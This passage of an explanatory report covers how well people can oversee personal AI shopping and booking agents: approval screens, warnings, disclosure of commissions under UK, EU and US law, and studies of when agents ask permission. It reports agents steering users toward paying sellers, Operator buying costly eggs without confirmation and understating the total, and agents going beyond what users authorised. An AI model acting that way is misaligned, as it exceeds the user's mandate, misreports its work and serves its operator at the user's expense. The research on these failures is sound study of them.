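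Participants in all these versions could see the promoted books, but the York user never sees the hotels that the agent left out.

Watching an agent work may not help people check its requests much, because they tend to look where the agent looks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants did half of the 16 tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other half. Supervision still helped them avoid manipulative designs. They did so more often when supervising than when working alone on ten tasks, equally often on four and less often on two. (The paper reports 14 improvements, apparently by including the ties.) Operator probably contributed to the improvement by stopping to ask for confirmation on five of the tasks.

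Several participants looked only at the product that Operator had picked. "I did not even see other ones", said one. Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and noticed only when looking at the website again, without following the agent, that the bags might be a smaller size. This participant said they would not have chosen those bags.

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, participants could read the agent's entire record and use a browser, but all of them still felt that the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they were trusting it to do a complete search but "can't really check that". Participants could check individual facts, but not whether the agent had overlooked a better source.

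### Screens that researchers have tested

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better approval screen helps people catch actions that look harmless in isolation. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file called "report" and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

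Eighty volunteers each made twelve decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
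| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last screen organised those facts without adding more. It repeated the user's instructions word for word and, directly above the buttons, explained in a sentence or two where the file came from and where it would go. This probably helped. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated a gain of 7.9 percentage points over the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests.

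The fuller screens also led people to refuse more good requests, which matters when bad ones are rare. Suppose ten requests in 1,000 are bad and people behave as they did in the experiment. With the best screen, they would refuse about three more bad requests than with the plainest one, but also nearly 60 more good ones. In practice, people who rarely see a bad request would probably refuse fewer requests, both good and bad.

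Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising a web agent's work and included some wrong answers. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because each design was tested on different tasks and only twelve people took part. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which may help explain the flowchart's low score, since it showed little except the process. A hotel confirmation could borrow from the list design by repeating the requirements "quiet" and "under £180", then stating how the agent interpreted them and how many of the 140 listings it opened.

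The researchers then built the list of requirements and assumptions into a full interface and tested it on twelve new people. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77%. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. It also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of seven. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this was because the interface showed green ticks beside each requirement, including some the agent had not really met.

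Warnings have had mixed results. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people used agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated, then said whether they had noticed anything unusual. With a warning at the start, they noticed something in 8.6% of cases. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. These comparisons are rough, because the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes and counts "unsure" answers as noticing. Some people who missed the manipulation trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, which they took as a sign of a well-run system.

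The alerts helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. Detection rose from 6.3% to 40% for a badly written cover letter, which anyone can read through. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for a travel agent that inflated a competitor's price to promote a preferred company. To catch that, a traveller would have had to look up the competitor's price. Operators would also have to identify suspicious output before they could show such an alert, and they have little reason to flag a preference they built in themselves.

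Participants' score for detecting sponsored books rose from 17.9% to 35.1% when the assistant warned them in advance and labelled those books as sponsored, but the share who chose a sponsored book did not fall significantly.

One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study suggested showing several options together and comparing them automatically, because a user "might not know all the options that are available". None of these experiments tested a confirmation screen that listed the options the agent had rejected.

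## What must users be told about an agent's commercial ties, and when?

Consumer law relies heavily on labels like those in the e-book experiment. In the UK, the EU and the United States, a business can usually take money from the sellers it recommends if it clearly discloses this. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules with search results, advertisements and reviews in mind, which consumers can see, but an agent that suggests a single hotel may not show its user any of them.

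### The UK's general rules

The UK has no law specifically about agents' commissions. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits businesses from misleading consumers, including by leaving out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. An operator must therefore disclose a commission if the average consumer would need to know about it. That need seems likely for hotel C in Ghent, which paid the operator 30 euros when a much better hotel paid 2. The need is less clear when every hotel pays the same commission.

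The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, published a report and guidance on agents in March 2026. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the report, warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. The CMA considers this likely to be unlawful if it harms consumers' economic interests.

The report ends with an imaginary agent that manages someone's shopping and finances. The agent looks for better deals on insurance, energy and broadband, negotiates, switches providers and buys things within limits the user sets. The CMA lists "hidden incentives or biased recommendations" among the risks, and suggests that the business train the agent to disclose its limitations, incentives and affiliations. It also suggests mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, audit logs, and clear liability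 if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. These suggestions illustrate good practice and are not rules.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. Breaking the law can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In one example, a deal-comparison service's agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest match. The business should prominently disclose how much of the market the agent looked at, what data it searched and any limitations in the results. It should also be open about how it ranks results and about its links with suppliers.

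Most of this also applies to an agent that shows only one hotel. The York agent could tell its user that it read 25 of 140 listings on a site that pays its operator. But the guidance doesn't settle whether "we may earn a commission" is enough, or whether the user must also be told the amount and what the rejected hotels would have paid. It also doesn't specify when a comparison service must reveal its links with suppliers.

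The CMA works with three other regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the FCA, the Information Commission and Ofcom, which regulates communications. On 30 October they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how they will cooperate. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about what it expects of firms that launch such agents. A week later the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for agents in financial services. Regulators can explain the law and say how they will enforce it, but new duties would generally need legislation or formal rules.

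When Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said users need "the right information at the right time", for example about the consequences of giving an agent more access to information or more freedom to act. Meta had already changed its terms and conditions after talks with the CMA, which considered the new terms fairer to consumers. The CMA is still reviewing how Muse works in practice, so it may say more about what Meta must tell users when a shop pays a fee.

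### The EU's rules for search results

A 2019 amendment added two specific rules about ranking to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. One prohibits a business from providing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements and any payments made specifically to rank a product higher. According to the amendment's preamble, such a payment can be indirect, for example a higher commission per sale. An ordinary listing fee doesn't count unless it is intended to improve the ranking.

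The other rule applies when a business lets consumers search for products from different sellers. The business must explain the main ranking criteria and their relative importance somewhere consumers can reach directly from the results. General search engines are exempt from this rule because separate legislation covers them.

The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence that a business gives to products, whatever technology it uses. A user could argue that an agent showing one hotel out of 140 has given that hotel all the prominence. The operator could reply that prominence is relative, so a ranking requires showing at least two products. If the agent books under a mandate and sends only a receipt, the operator could add that it never provided any search results.

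The choice between these readings affects what a regulator has to prove. Hiding a paid ranking is on the directive's list of practices that are always unfair. If that prohibition doesn't apply, the regulator can still rely on the general rule against misleading omissions, but must show that the missing information was likely to affect the average consumer's decision.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark advertisements, identify who paid for them, and explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at its users' request. A booking site fits this definition, but an agent that privately messages one person probably doesn't. The site could therefore correctly label a hotel as an advertisement, and the agent could read the label without telling the user.

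On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, keep the directive's substance, and add almost twenty new obligations. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomed much of the proposal on the day it appeared, but left open whether it would adequately protect people who use AI agents. For now, the 2019 rules remain in force.

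### Material connections in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its Endorsement Guides explain how it applies this power to recommendations. If an endorser has a connection with the seller that could affect how much weight people give to the endorsement, and people wouldn't expect that connection, the endorser or seller must disclose it clearly and conspicuously. A sales commission is an example of such a material connection.

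The Guides define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. An agent's statement that hotel C is the best choice seems to fit this definition when the agent's operator earns a commission from that hotel. But the definition covers only messages. If the agent reorders printer paper under a mandate, the first thing the user sees may be a receipt, which is hardly promotional.

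In 2013, FTC staff considered answers that contain only one result. They told search engine companies that a voice service should say aloud when a result is an advertisement, and gave the example of someone who asks for a popular Italian restaurant. The same principle would require a personal AI agent to disclose a paid placement in whatever form it gives its answer.

In 2020 the FTC also settled a case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, for $350,000. LendEDU had described its rankings as objective while selling positions in them. An operator that falsely promised that fees did not influence its agent would take a similar risk. The FTC would find it harder to pursue an operator that made no such promise, because it would have to show that users reasonably assumed the agent was neutral.

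*Designing Loyalty* (Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, concludes that the Guides should in theory cover agents, but that nobody yet knows how the FTC will enforce them. The agency's best-known cases against AI companies have concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do, not whom the product served.

### What a human agent would have to disclose

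Agency law sets a stricter standard for people who act on someone else's behalf. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency summarises American court decisions, and judges often follow it although it isn't binding. It bars an agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with work done for the principal. A human buying agent who accepts 30 euros from hotel C without the principal's consent breaches this duty, even if C is a good hotel.

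Under Section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal's consent counts only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly, and discloses every material fact that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The consent must cover either a particular transaction or a specified type of transaction that could be expected in the ordinary course of the work.

Section 8.06 allows consent in advance, so an agent wouldn't have to ask again for every hotel. A user could agree at the start that the operator may take commissions of up to 12 euros from hotels in Ghent. But a sentence in the terms and conditions about possible payments from "partners" would probably not be enough, since most people would judge a 2-euro commission differently from a 30-euro one. The principal (here, the user) can also say that they don't want to know the details, so someone who dislikes notices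 could decline them, provided the choice was really theirs.

However, this standard may not apply to operators. Smith and colleagues point out that American law treats software as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an AI agent can't owe legal duties. They also think courts are unlikely to treat the developer or operator as the user's agent, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. The same uncertainty affects whether an AI agent's acts bind its user.

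### The case for a duty of loyalty

Smith and colleagues want the US Congress to pass a law requiring both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task. They argue that disclosure works only if people have the time and skill to assess it and can go elsewhere if they dislike what they learn. A user may not see which options the agent rejected or why, and may never see an approval screen.

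The proposal would place four main obligations on companies. They would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and revenue sharing. They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. And they would need explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

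The ban on steering would go further than current disclosure law. One example in the brief is a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. A disclosure rule would allow this if the operator disclosed the affiliation, but the proposed duty would prohibit it even then.

Congress has taken only a tentative step in this direction. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers to register with the FTC and prohibit agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm the user. It was still a discussion draft when Smith and colleagues described it in August.

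One objection to a duty of loyalty comes from *AI Agents are not ready*, which points out that agency law assumes two parties, a principal and an agent, whereas trainers, hosts, application developers and users all influence what an AI agent does. If a travel company rents a model that happens to favour big hotel chains, it isn't obvious who has been disloyal. Smith and colleagues avoid the question of whether software can be loyal by placing the duty on companies, but a court would still have to divide the blame among those companies.

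Companies also owe duties to their shareholders, which can conflict with loyalty to users. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised an earlier proposal to make online platforms loyal to their users. They doubted that a company could put users first when its business depended on advertising to them. Smith and colleagues answer that healthcare and finance already balance duties to patients and clients against duties to shareholders. That comparison is weakest for operators that rely on advertising or commissions, because a doctor's income doesn't usually depend on what patients buy from other businesses. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) notes that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which run large platforms, also want to develop or steer the leading agents.

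"Best interests" can also be hard to define. A court could easily condemn an operator that hid hotel A to earn 28 euros more, but it would struggle to decide whether a loyal agent should have preferred a quiet hotel to one near the centre. A narrower duty not to let payments influence the choice would avoid most such arguments, but it would not cover harm from other causes, such as careless searching.

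Customers could create some of the pressure for agents to be loyal. Aguirre, Dempsey and Surden, in *AI loyalty*, expect loyal products to appeal to users and consider remedies ranging from market forces to strong regulation. But competition can reward loyalty only if customers can recognise it, and the Ghent user who got C had no way of knowing about A. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, proposes a framework for testing loyalty as something that can be promised in a contract and observed by outsiders. Published test results could help users choose an operator even without a new law.

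The proposed duty also wouldn't help the York couple at first, because Smith and colleagues would apply it to healthcare and finance before hotels and shops, despite using a travel example. They concede that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough to enforce it, because users rarely notice that an agent has steered them, and each loses too little to justify a claim.

### A signed form and a hidden commission

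Courts have long dealt with customers who sign a contract without knowing who paid whom. On 1 August 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled on three such cases together in Hopcraft v Close Brothers. Each customer had bought a used car on credit, and the lender had paid a commission to the dealer who arranged the loan.

The Supreme Court rejected the Court of Appeal's finding that the dealers owed their customers a duty of loyalty. It reasoned that a dealer trying to sell a car is plainly pursuing its own interests, and that offering to find a loan is not a promise to set those interests aside. Without that duty, the customers' claims that the commissions were bribes also failed.

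One customer, Marcus Johnson, still won. The commission on his loan was £1,650.95, a quarter of what he borrowed and 55% of the total cost of the credit. His paperwork suggested that the dealer chose from a panel of lenders, but the dealer had agreed to give one lender the first opportunity to make the loan. Johnson had signed a document that mentioned a possible commission, but he hadn't read it. The court doubted that the lender could expect a customer like him to read and understand such documents, and noted that the statement about commission was not prominent. It ruled that his relationship with the lender was unfair under the Consumer Credit Act 1974 and awarded him the commission plus interest.

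Johnson's signature therefore didn't protect the lender. The size of the payment and the hidden tie both counted against the lender, and a vague statement in the paperwork didn't make up for either. An operator whose terms mention unspecified partners could face a similar argument only if its agent arranged a loan, because the provision that helped Johnson applies to credit agreements. If the York couple paid for their room by debit card, they would have to rely on general consumer law.

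The Supreme Court's reasoning on loyalty could help some agent users more than it helped car buyers. A car dealer sells its own cars, but an operator that advertises an agent as working for its user appears to promise something closer to loyalty. In an earlier case, FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners (2014), a company negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for investors while taking 10 million euros from the seller, and the court ruled that the money belonged to the investors. The operator of a personal AI agent could fall somewhere between that company and the car dealer, depending on what it promises, while a shop offering its own assistant would look much more like the dealer.

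### What people do with a disclosure

Even a clear disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, then received a suggestion from an adviser who could examine it closely. Estimators earned money for accuracy, as did some advisers when their estimator was accurate. Other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and only some of the estimators paired with them knew about this conflict of interest.

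Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Estimators who knew about the conflict subtracted more from the advice, about $6 instead of $3.35, but this didn't make up for the extra $4 their advisers had added. These estimators were less accurate and earned less than those who didn't know about the conflict.

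Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected the estimators to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt free to mislead someone who had been warned. The second reason presumably doesn't apply to software, but an operator could tune its agent to recommend a partner's hotel more warmly after adding a label, if testing showed that this restored the lost sales.

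Disclosures can also distort comparisons. In 2004 the FTC published an experiment by its economists James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo, in which more than 500 recent mortgage customers compared the costs of a loan from a broker and a loan directly from a lender. Some also saw a proposed notice about the broker's compensation that only brokers would have had to provide. When the broker's loan was cheaper, about 90% of people who didn't see the notice recognised this, compared with about two-thirds of those who did. Many apparently thought the compensation was an extra cost, although the loan's price already included it.

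A hotel confirmation could mislead users if it said "we earn £12 from this booking" beside one hotel and nothing beside another. Users might add £12 to the first hotel's price, or assume the second was the unbiased choice when it could cost £20 more and belong to the operator. Showing the full price prominently and describing every kind of tie, including ownership, in the same format would reduce this risk.

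People may also follow advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but could be more likely to follow it, partly because refusing would seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure fell when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. This problem may well be smaller with AI, because a user who rejects an agent's hotel suggestion on a phone already has privacy and is unlikely to worry about offending it.

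The e-book experiment is the most relevant recent test because its participants talked to an AI shopping assistant. A warning and labels made them better at recognising sponsored books, but not significantly less likely to choose one. Some may have liked the book regardless. Participants also still saw the assistant's persuasive descriptions and had no independent comparison.

Disclosure may change the adviser's behaviour more than the customer's. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to avoid it, and their advice improved. An operator might likewise drop a 30-euro commission that would look bad to users. This is a good reason to require operators to disclose the actual amount, because they can write "we may receive a commission" whether they get 2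 euros or 30.

### Before the search, beside the shortlist or at payment

Existing law gives only partial guidance on timing. The EU's ranking rules require disclosure with the search results, while section 8.06 of the Restatement requires it before the user consents, which may happen before the search or for a particular booking. The experiments above looked at whether people knew about a conflict, not when they learned of it. The Ghent hotel example suggests what difference timing could make.

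| When the user learns of the commission | What the operator can disclose | What the user can still do | What the user still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Which kinds of sellers pay, and how much | Use another agent or restrict paid options | Which hotel the agent will propose |
| Beside the shortlist | The commission from each hotel shown | Compare them or ask for more | Knowledge of hotels that the agent left out |
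| At payment | The commission from the chosen hotel | Refuse and start again | Other hotels to compare |

A disclosure made only at payment can be accurate and still not change the user's decision. Suppose the user learns at payment that hotel C pays the operator 30 euros. C is still worth 10 euros more to them than its price, and searching on their own is still worth only 5 euros, so the commission by itself gives them no reason to refuse. The disclosure helps only if it makes them suspect that the agent passed over something better. Because searching costs them 15 euros, they would have to expect a hotel worth more than 25 euros above its price to refuse C.

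A notice beside the shortlist is more useful, but mainly when the user can't judge the hotels directly. If the agent shows A, B and C and describes them accurately, the user picks A without needing to know about commissions. If the agent describes C too generously, a notice of its 30-euro commission gives the user a reason to check the description. And if the agent shows only C and the even worse hotel D, the user will still pick C, even with a notice beside each.

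Users who are told about commissions before the search can still influence which hotels the agent considers. They can tell the agent to ignore commissions, to include the best hotel that pays none, or to search a second site. They can also give the task to another operator before sharing any personal data. But users have the least reason to read a notice at this stage, and if it appears only at sign-up, they may have forgotten it by the time they book a hotel months later. A short notice at the start of a task would be easier to connect with the choice ahead.

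The agent could give all three notices without repeating the same text. Before searching, it could state that hotels pay its operator between 2 and 30 euros and ask whether the user wants to exclude paid listings. Beside the shortlist, it could give each hotel's commission and identify the hotel it would have proposed if all commissions were equal. At payment, it would need to repeat only the chosen hotel's commission. The second notice would help most in Ghent because it would show the user A, but the user would have to trust the operator to make the comparison honestly.

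A mandate changes this order, because the user may not see a shortlist or a payment screen. The operator would then have to disclose its commissions before the user signs the mandate, and ask for approval again if they rose. Otherwise, a user who authorised purchases when the commission was 2 euros could find that the operator now earns 30.

### Banning payments or bias

Regulators have sometimes banned payments they judged too harmful for disclosure to fix. At the end of 2012, the UK stopped financial advisers from taking commissions from the companies whose investment products they recommended, so advisers now charge their clients instead. In January 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority banned car-finance commissions that rose with the interest rate the dealer set. These commissions had rewarded dealers for making loans more expensive, and the regulator estimated that the ban would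 save customers £165 million a year.

The 2021 ban targeted one kind of commission and left others in place. A similar rule for agents could let hotels pay operators but require every hotel to pay the same fee. The operator in Ghent would then have no reason to prefer C to A. But it would still gain from persuading the user to book something, and it might leave out hotels that refused to pay.

A complete ban would remove that bias too, but agents would need another source of income. Financial advice became more expensive up front for many small investors after 2012, and some went without it. If agents could earn money only from subscriptions, people who couldn't afford a subscription might have to search alone or use a weaker agent. For a £12 purchase, a free agent that earns a small, uniform fee may well be better than no agent.

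The other alternative is to regulate how the options appear. In the early 1980s, U.S. travel agents booked flights through computer reservation systems owned by airlines. The largest were American Airlines' Sabre and United's Apollo. These systems listed their owners' flights ahead of competing ones. Travel agents made most bookings from the first screen, so a better flight on the third screen could easily go unsold. Robert Crandall, American's president, defended the practice before Congress as the competitive reason for building the system.

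In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, prohibited airline-owned reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights in their main display. The systems had to apply the same criteria to every airline and reveal the criteria and their weights to anyone who asked. The rule didn't specify the criteria, so the owners could look for neutral-sounding ones that favored their own schedules. Airlines also found that selling one flight under two airlines' codes filled more lines on the screen and pushed competitors down.

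The Department of Transportation ended the rules in 2004, when US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and customers could compare fares online. In 2016 it adopted a weaker rule for websites that sell air travel, which allowed bias for or against particular airlines if the site disclosed it. The EU introduced a code for reservation systems in 1989. Its more recent Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest platforms from ranking their own products more favourably than competitors' similar products. The Act can cover virtual assistants, but only after the European Commission designates a particular service.

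An equivalent rule for agents would prohibit them from using commissions, ownership or partnerships to decide where to search, what to discard and what to propose. It would have to cover the shortlist as well as the final display, because a neutral list of three hotels is little use if the operator's partners supplied all three. Compliance would also be harder to check than in 1984. A reservation system had explicit weights, whereas a language model may favour a well-known hotel chain even though nobody instructed it to. Inspectors could require the operator to remove all payment information from the agent's instructions and data, then run the same requests with and without it. If hotel C appeared only when the information about the 30 euros was included, that would show the payment had influenced the result.

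## Can an agent tell when it should ask?

In early 2025 a journalist asked Operator, OpenAI's first web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged it in to his grocery accounts, which had his credit cards on file, and later walked away from the computer. A few minutes after that, his phone alerted him to a purchase. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) reports that the eggs cost $13.19 and that delivery, service, priority handling, a tip and a bag added $18.24, for a total of $31.43. Operator had already found eggs for $5.99 at another shop, which had a $20 minimum order. It told him about the purchase only after making it, and gave the total as $19.68.

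Operator should have asked for confirmation before paying. OpenAI replied that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun tightening the requirements. It was also working on detecting ambiguous situations in which the model should ask by default.

OpenAI already knew that the safeguard sometimes failed. Its *Operator System Card* (2025), published at the agent's launch, describes a test on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. If that rate held for purchases, Operator would complete about four of every 50 without asking the user first.

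The rule was also clear. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of what appeared to be Operator's instructions. They required confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase. They also prohibited asking before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart. Operator could therefore have followed its instructions and still switched to the more expensive shop without asking.

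The confirmation failed because it depended on the model to stop itself. ChatGPT Wallet's security check doesn't depend on that, though a wallet can't protect a card the user has already saved with a shop. Many other approval points still depend on the agent to recognize that it has reached one.

### Testing the decision to ask

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, October 2026) tests how well ten models judge when to ask. It has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each consists of an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"), ask for a missing fact ("Which of these two files do you mean?") or refuse.

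Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in only one feature. Twelve pairs vary each of four features: whether the user requested the action, how high the stakes are, whether the action is reversible, and whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 pm. One user has told it to make that change, and the other has only asked it to check the calendar for conflicts. The egg purchase was similar, because the journalist had written "find" and Operator behaved as if he had written "buy".

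Three computer science students labelled every scenario, and at least two of them agreed on 149. The majority would have let the agent act in 69 of these and wanted it to ask for permission in 71. Each model then judged every scenario five times. The models' answers matched the majority's 50.6% to 73.4% of the time. When two students agreed, the third gave the same label only 74% to 80% of the time, depending on which student was the third.

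Pochampally also wrote a keyword rule. Under this rule, an agent asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, asks for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the user's instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only nine of the 48 matched pairs.

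These two results are compatible because agreement is measured on each scenario separately. Suppose the agent proposes paying for a refundable hotel room in one scenario and a non-refundable one in its twin. If the students want the agent to ask in both cases, a rule that asks whenever the word "payment" appears matches their answers both times, even though it ignores the refund terms. The students' answers often changed little within a pair. Their share of votes for acting fell in the riskier version of only 20 of the 48 pairs, so a rule that recognised the general type of situation could score well without detecting the difference in risk.

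The keyword rule is a counterexample that Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, and it would probably do worse on new ones. The models responded to the changes in 22 to 34 of the pairs, more than the rule did. But the model with the highest agreement, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, acted just as often when the stakes rose. An operator that chose a model by its agreement score alone could pick one that treats cheap and expensive purchases alike.

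Responding to a change isn't always right either. When the user hadn't requested the action, every model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, but a majority of the students still let the agent act in eight of those twelve scenarios. The models' strictness would have prevented the egg purchase, provided they were equally strict when carrying out a task.

### Saying one thing and doing another

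How often a model chose to act also depended on how Pochampally presented the question. For 48 of the scenarios, the models faced the same decision in five formats: the original menu of responses, the same menu in varying order, a shorter version, a version worded like a policy, and an open question without a menu. Across these formats, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of acting varied by at most 4.2 percentage points, while GPT-OSS-20B's varied by 52.5 points. An operator that tests its agent with one set of instructions and releases it with another may therefore have little idea how often the agent will ask.

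Pochampally then turned the same 48 scenarios into tasks and gave the models 15 simulated tools. The models now had to choose their own actions instead of judging a proposed one, but they could still ask the user questions. Every model asked less often than it had when judging proposed actions.

| Model | Agreement with the students | Largest shift from rewording (points) | Asked when judging | Asked when doing the task |
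|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 23.8 | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 17.1 | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 11.7 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 4.2 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 30.0 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 8.3 | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 17.5 | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 8.3 | 19.2% | 15.8% |
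| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 47.5 | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 52.5 | 10.0% | 0.4% |

The two models that looked most careful as judges had the largest drops when they carried out tasks themselves. The cause is uncertain because several things differed between the two tests. For example, the judging test named permission as an issue, while the tasks never mentioned it. Some of the drop may be harmless, since a model that chooses its own action can choose a milder one. But a personal AI agent works in conditions much closer to those of the tasks, so a good score on the judging test is weak evidence that it will stop to ask before it acts.

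When the models did ask, a plain "yes" often wasn't a full answer. Pochampally replied to 227 of their questions with a fixed approval. About half were simple requests for permission, and the models went ahead in 97.5% of those cases. The rest offered alternatives, were about timing, or mixed permission with a request for information, and the models acted less often when the reply to these was a bare "yes". A user needs more than an approve button to answer a question like "The hotel on the side street or the one by the river?"

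The models did far better when a written policy determined whether they should act or ask. Three of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, took a separate test of such decisions and scored between 97.3% and 100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The three models made no mistakes on another 17 decisions adapted from a customer service test.

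So these models can generally follow a rule about asking, but have more trouble deciding without one. The egg purchase is a partial exception, because Operator apparently had a clear rule. But it used an older model and had to apply the rule after many clicks on a live website, while Pochampally's cases put the policy and the relevant facts side by side. Newer models may still have trouble with long tasks. Pochampally cites *AuthorizationBench* (2026), which built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they asked first.

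### A good match is not permission

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan argue in *Preference Is Not Permission* (October 2026) that an agent can know what a shopper likes without having the authority to buy it. Suppose an agent knows that someone dislikes narrow shoes and finds a discounted pair with a wide toe. Whether it should buy them without asking also depends on whether the listing gives enough information to tell that they fit, whether they can be returned, how the price compares with what the shopper usually pays, and whether there is any hurry.

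The experiment used fictional product details based on real reviews of clothes and hotels. Each set began with a case in which everything favoured buying. The other cases changed one factor, or occasionally two, but kept the same product and request. Fifteen people imagined themselves as the shopper and chose whether the agent should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. Together they judged 270 cases. Even when everything favoured the purchase, they withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers.

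Sixteen models, given the same kinds of case, still went ahead 89% of the time when the details described the product as a poor match for the shopper's taste. They were more careful when evidence was missing or conflicting, such as a hotel listing with no information about noise for a guest who wants quiet. But this depended heavily on the user's standing instruction. The models almost never bought on weak evidence when told to buy only if certain, but held back in only about 60% of such cases when told just to buy the best match. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or contradictory. As in Pochampally's tasks, models didn't reliably stop when they recognised a reason to.

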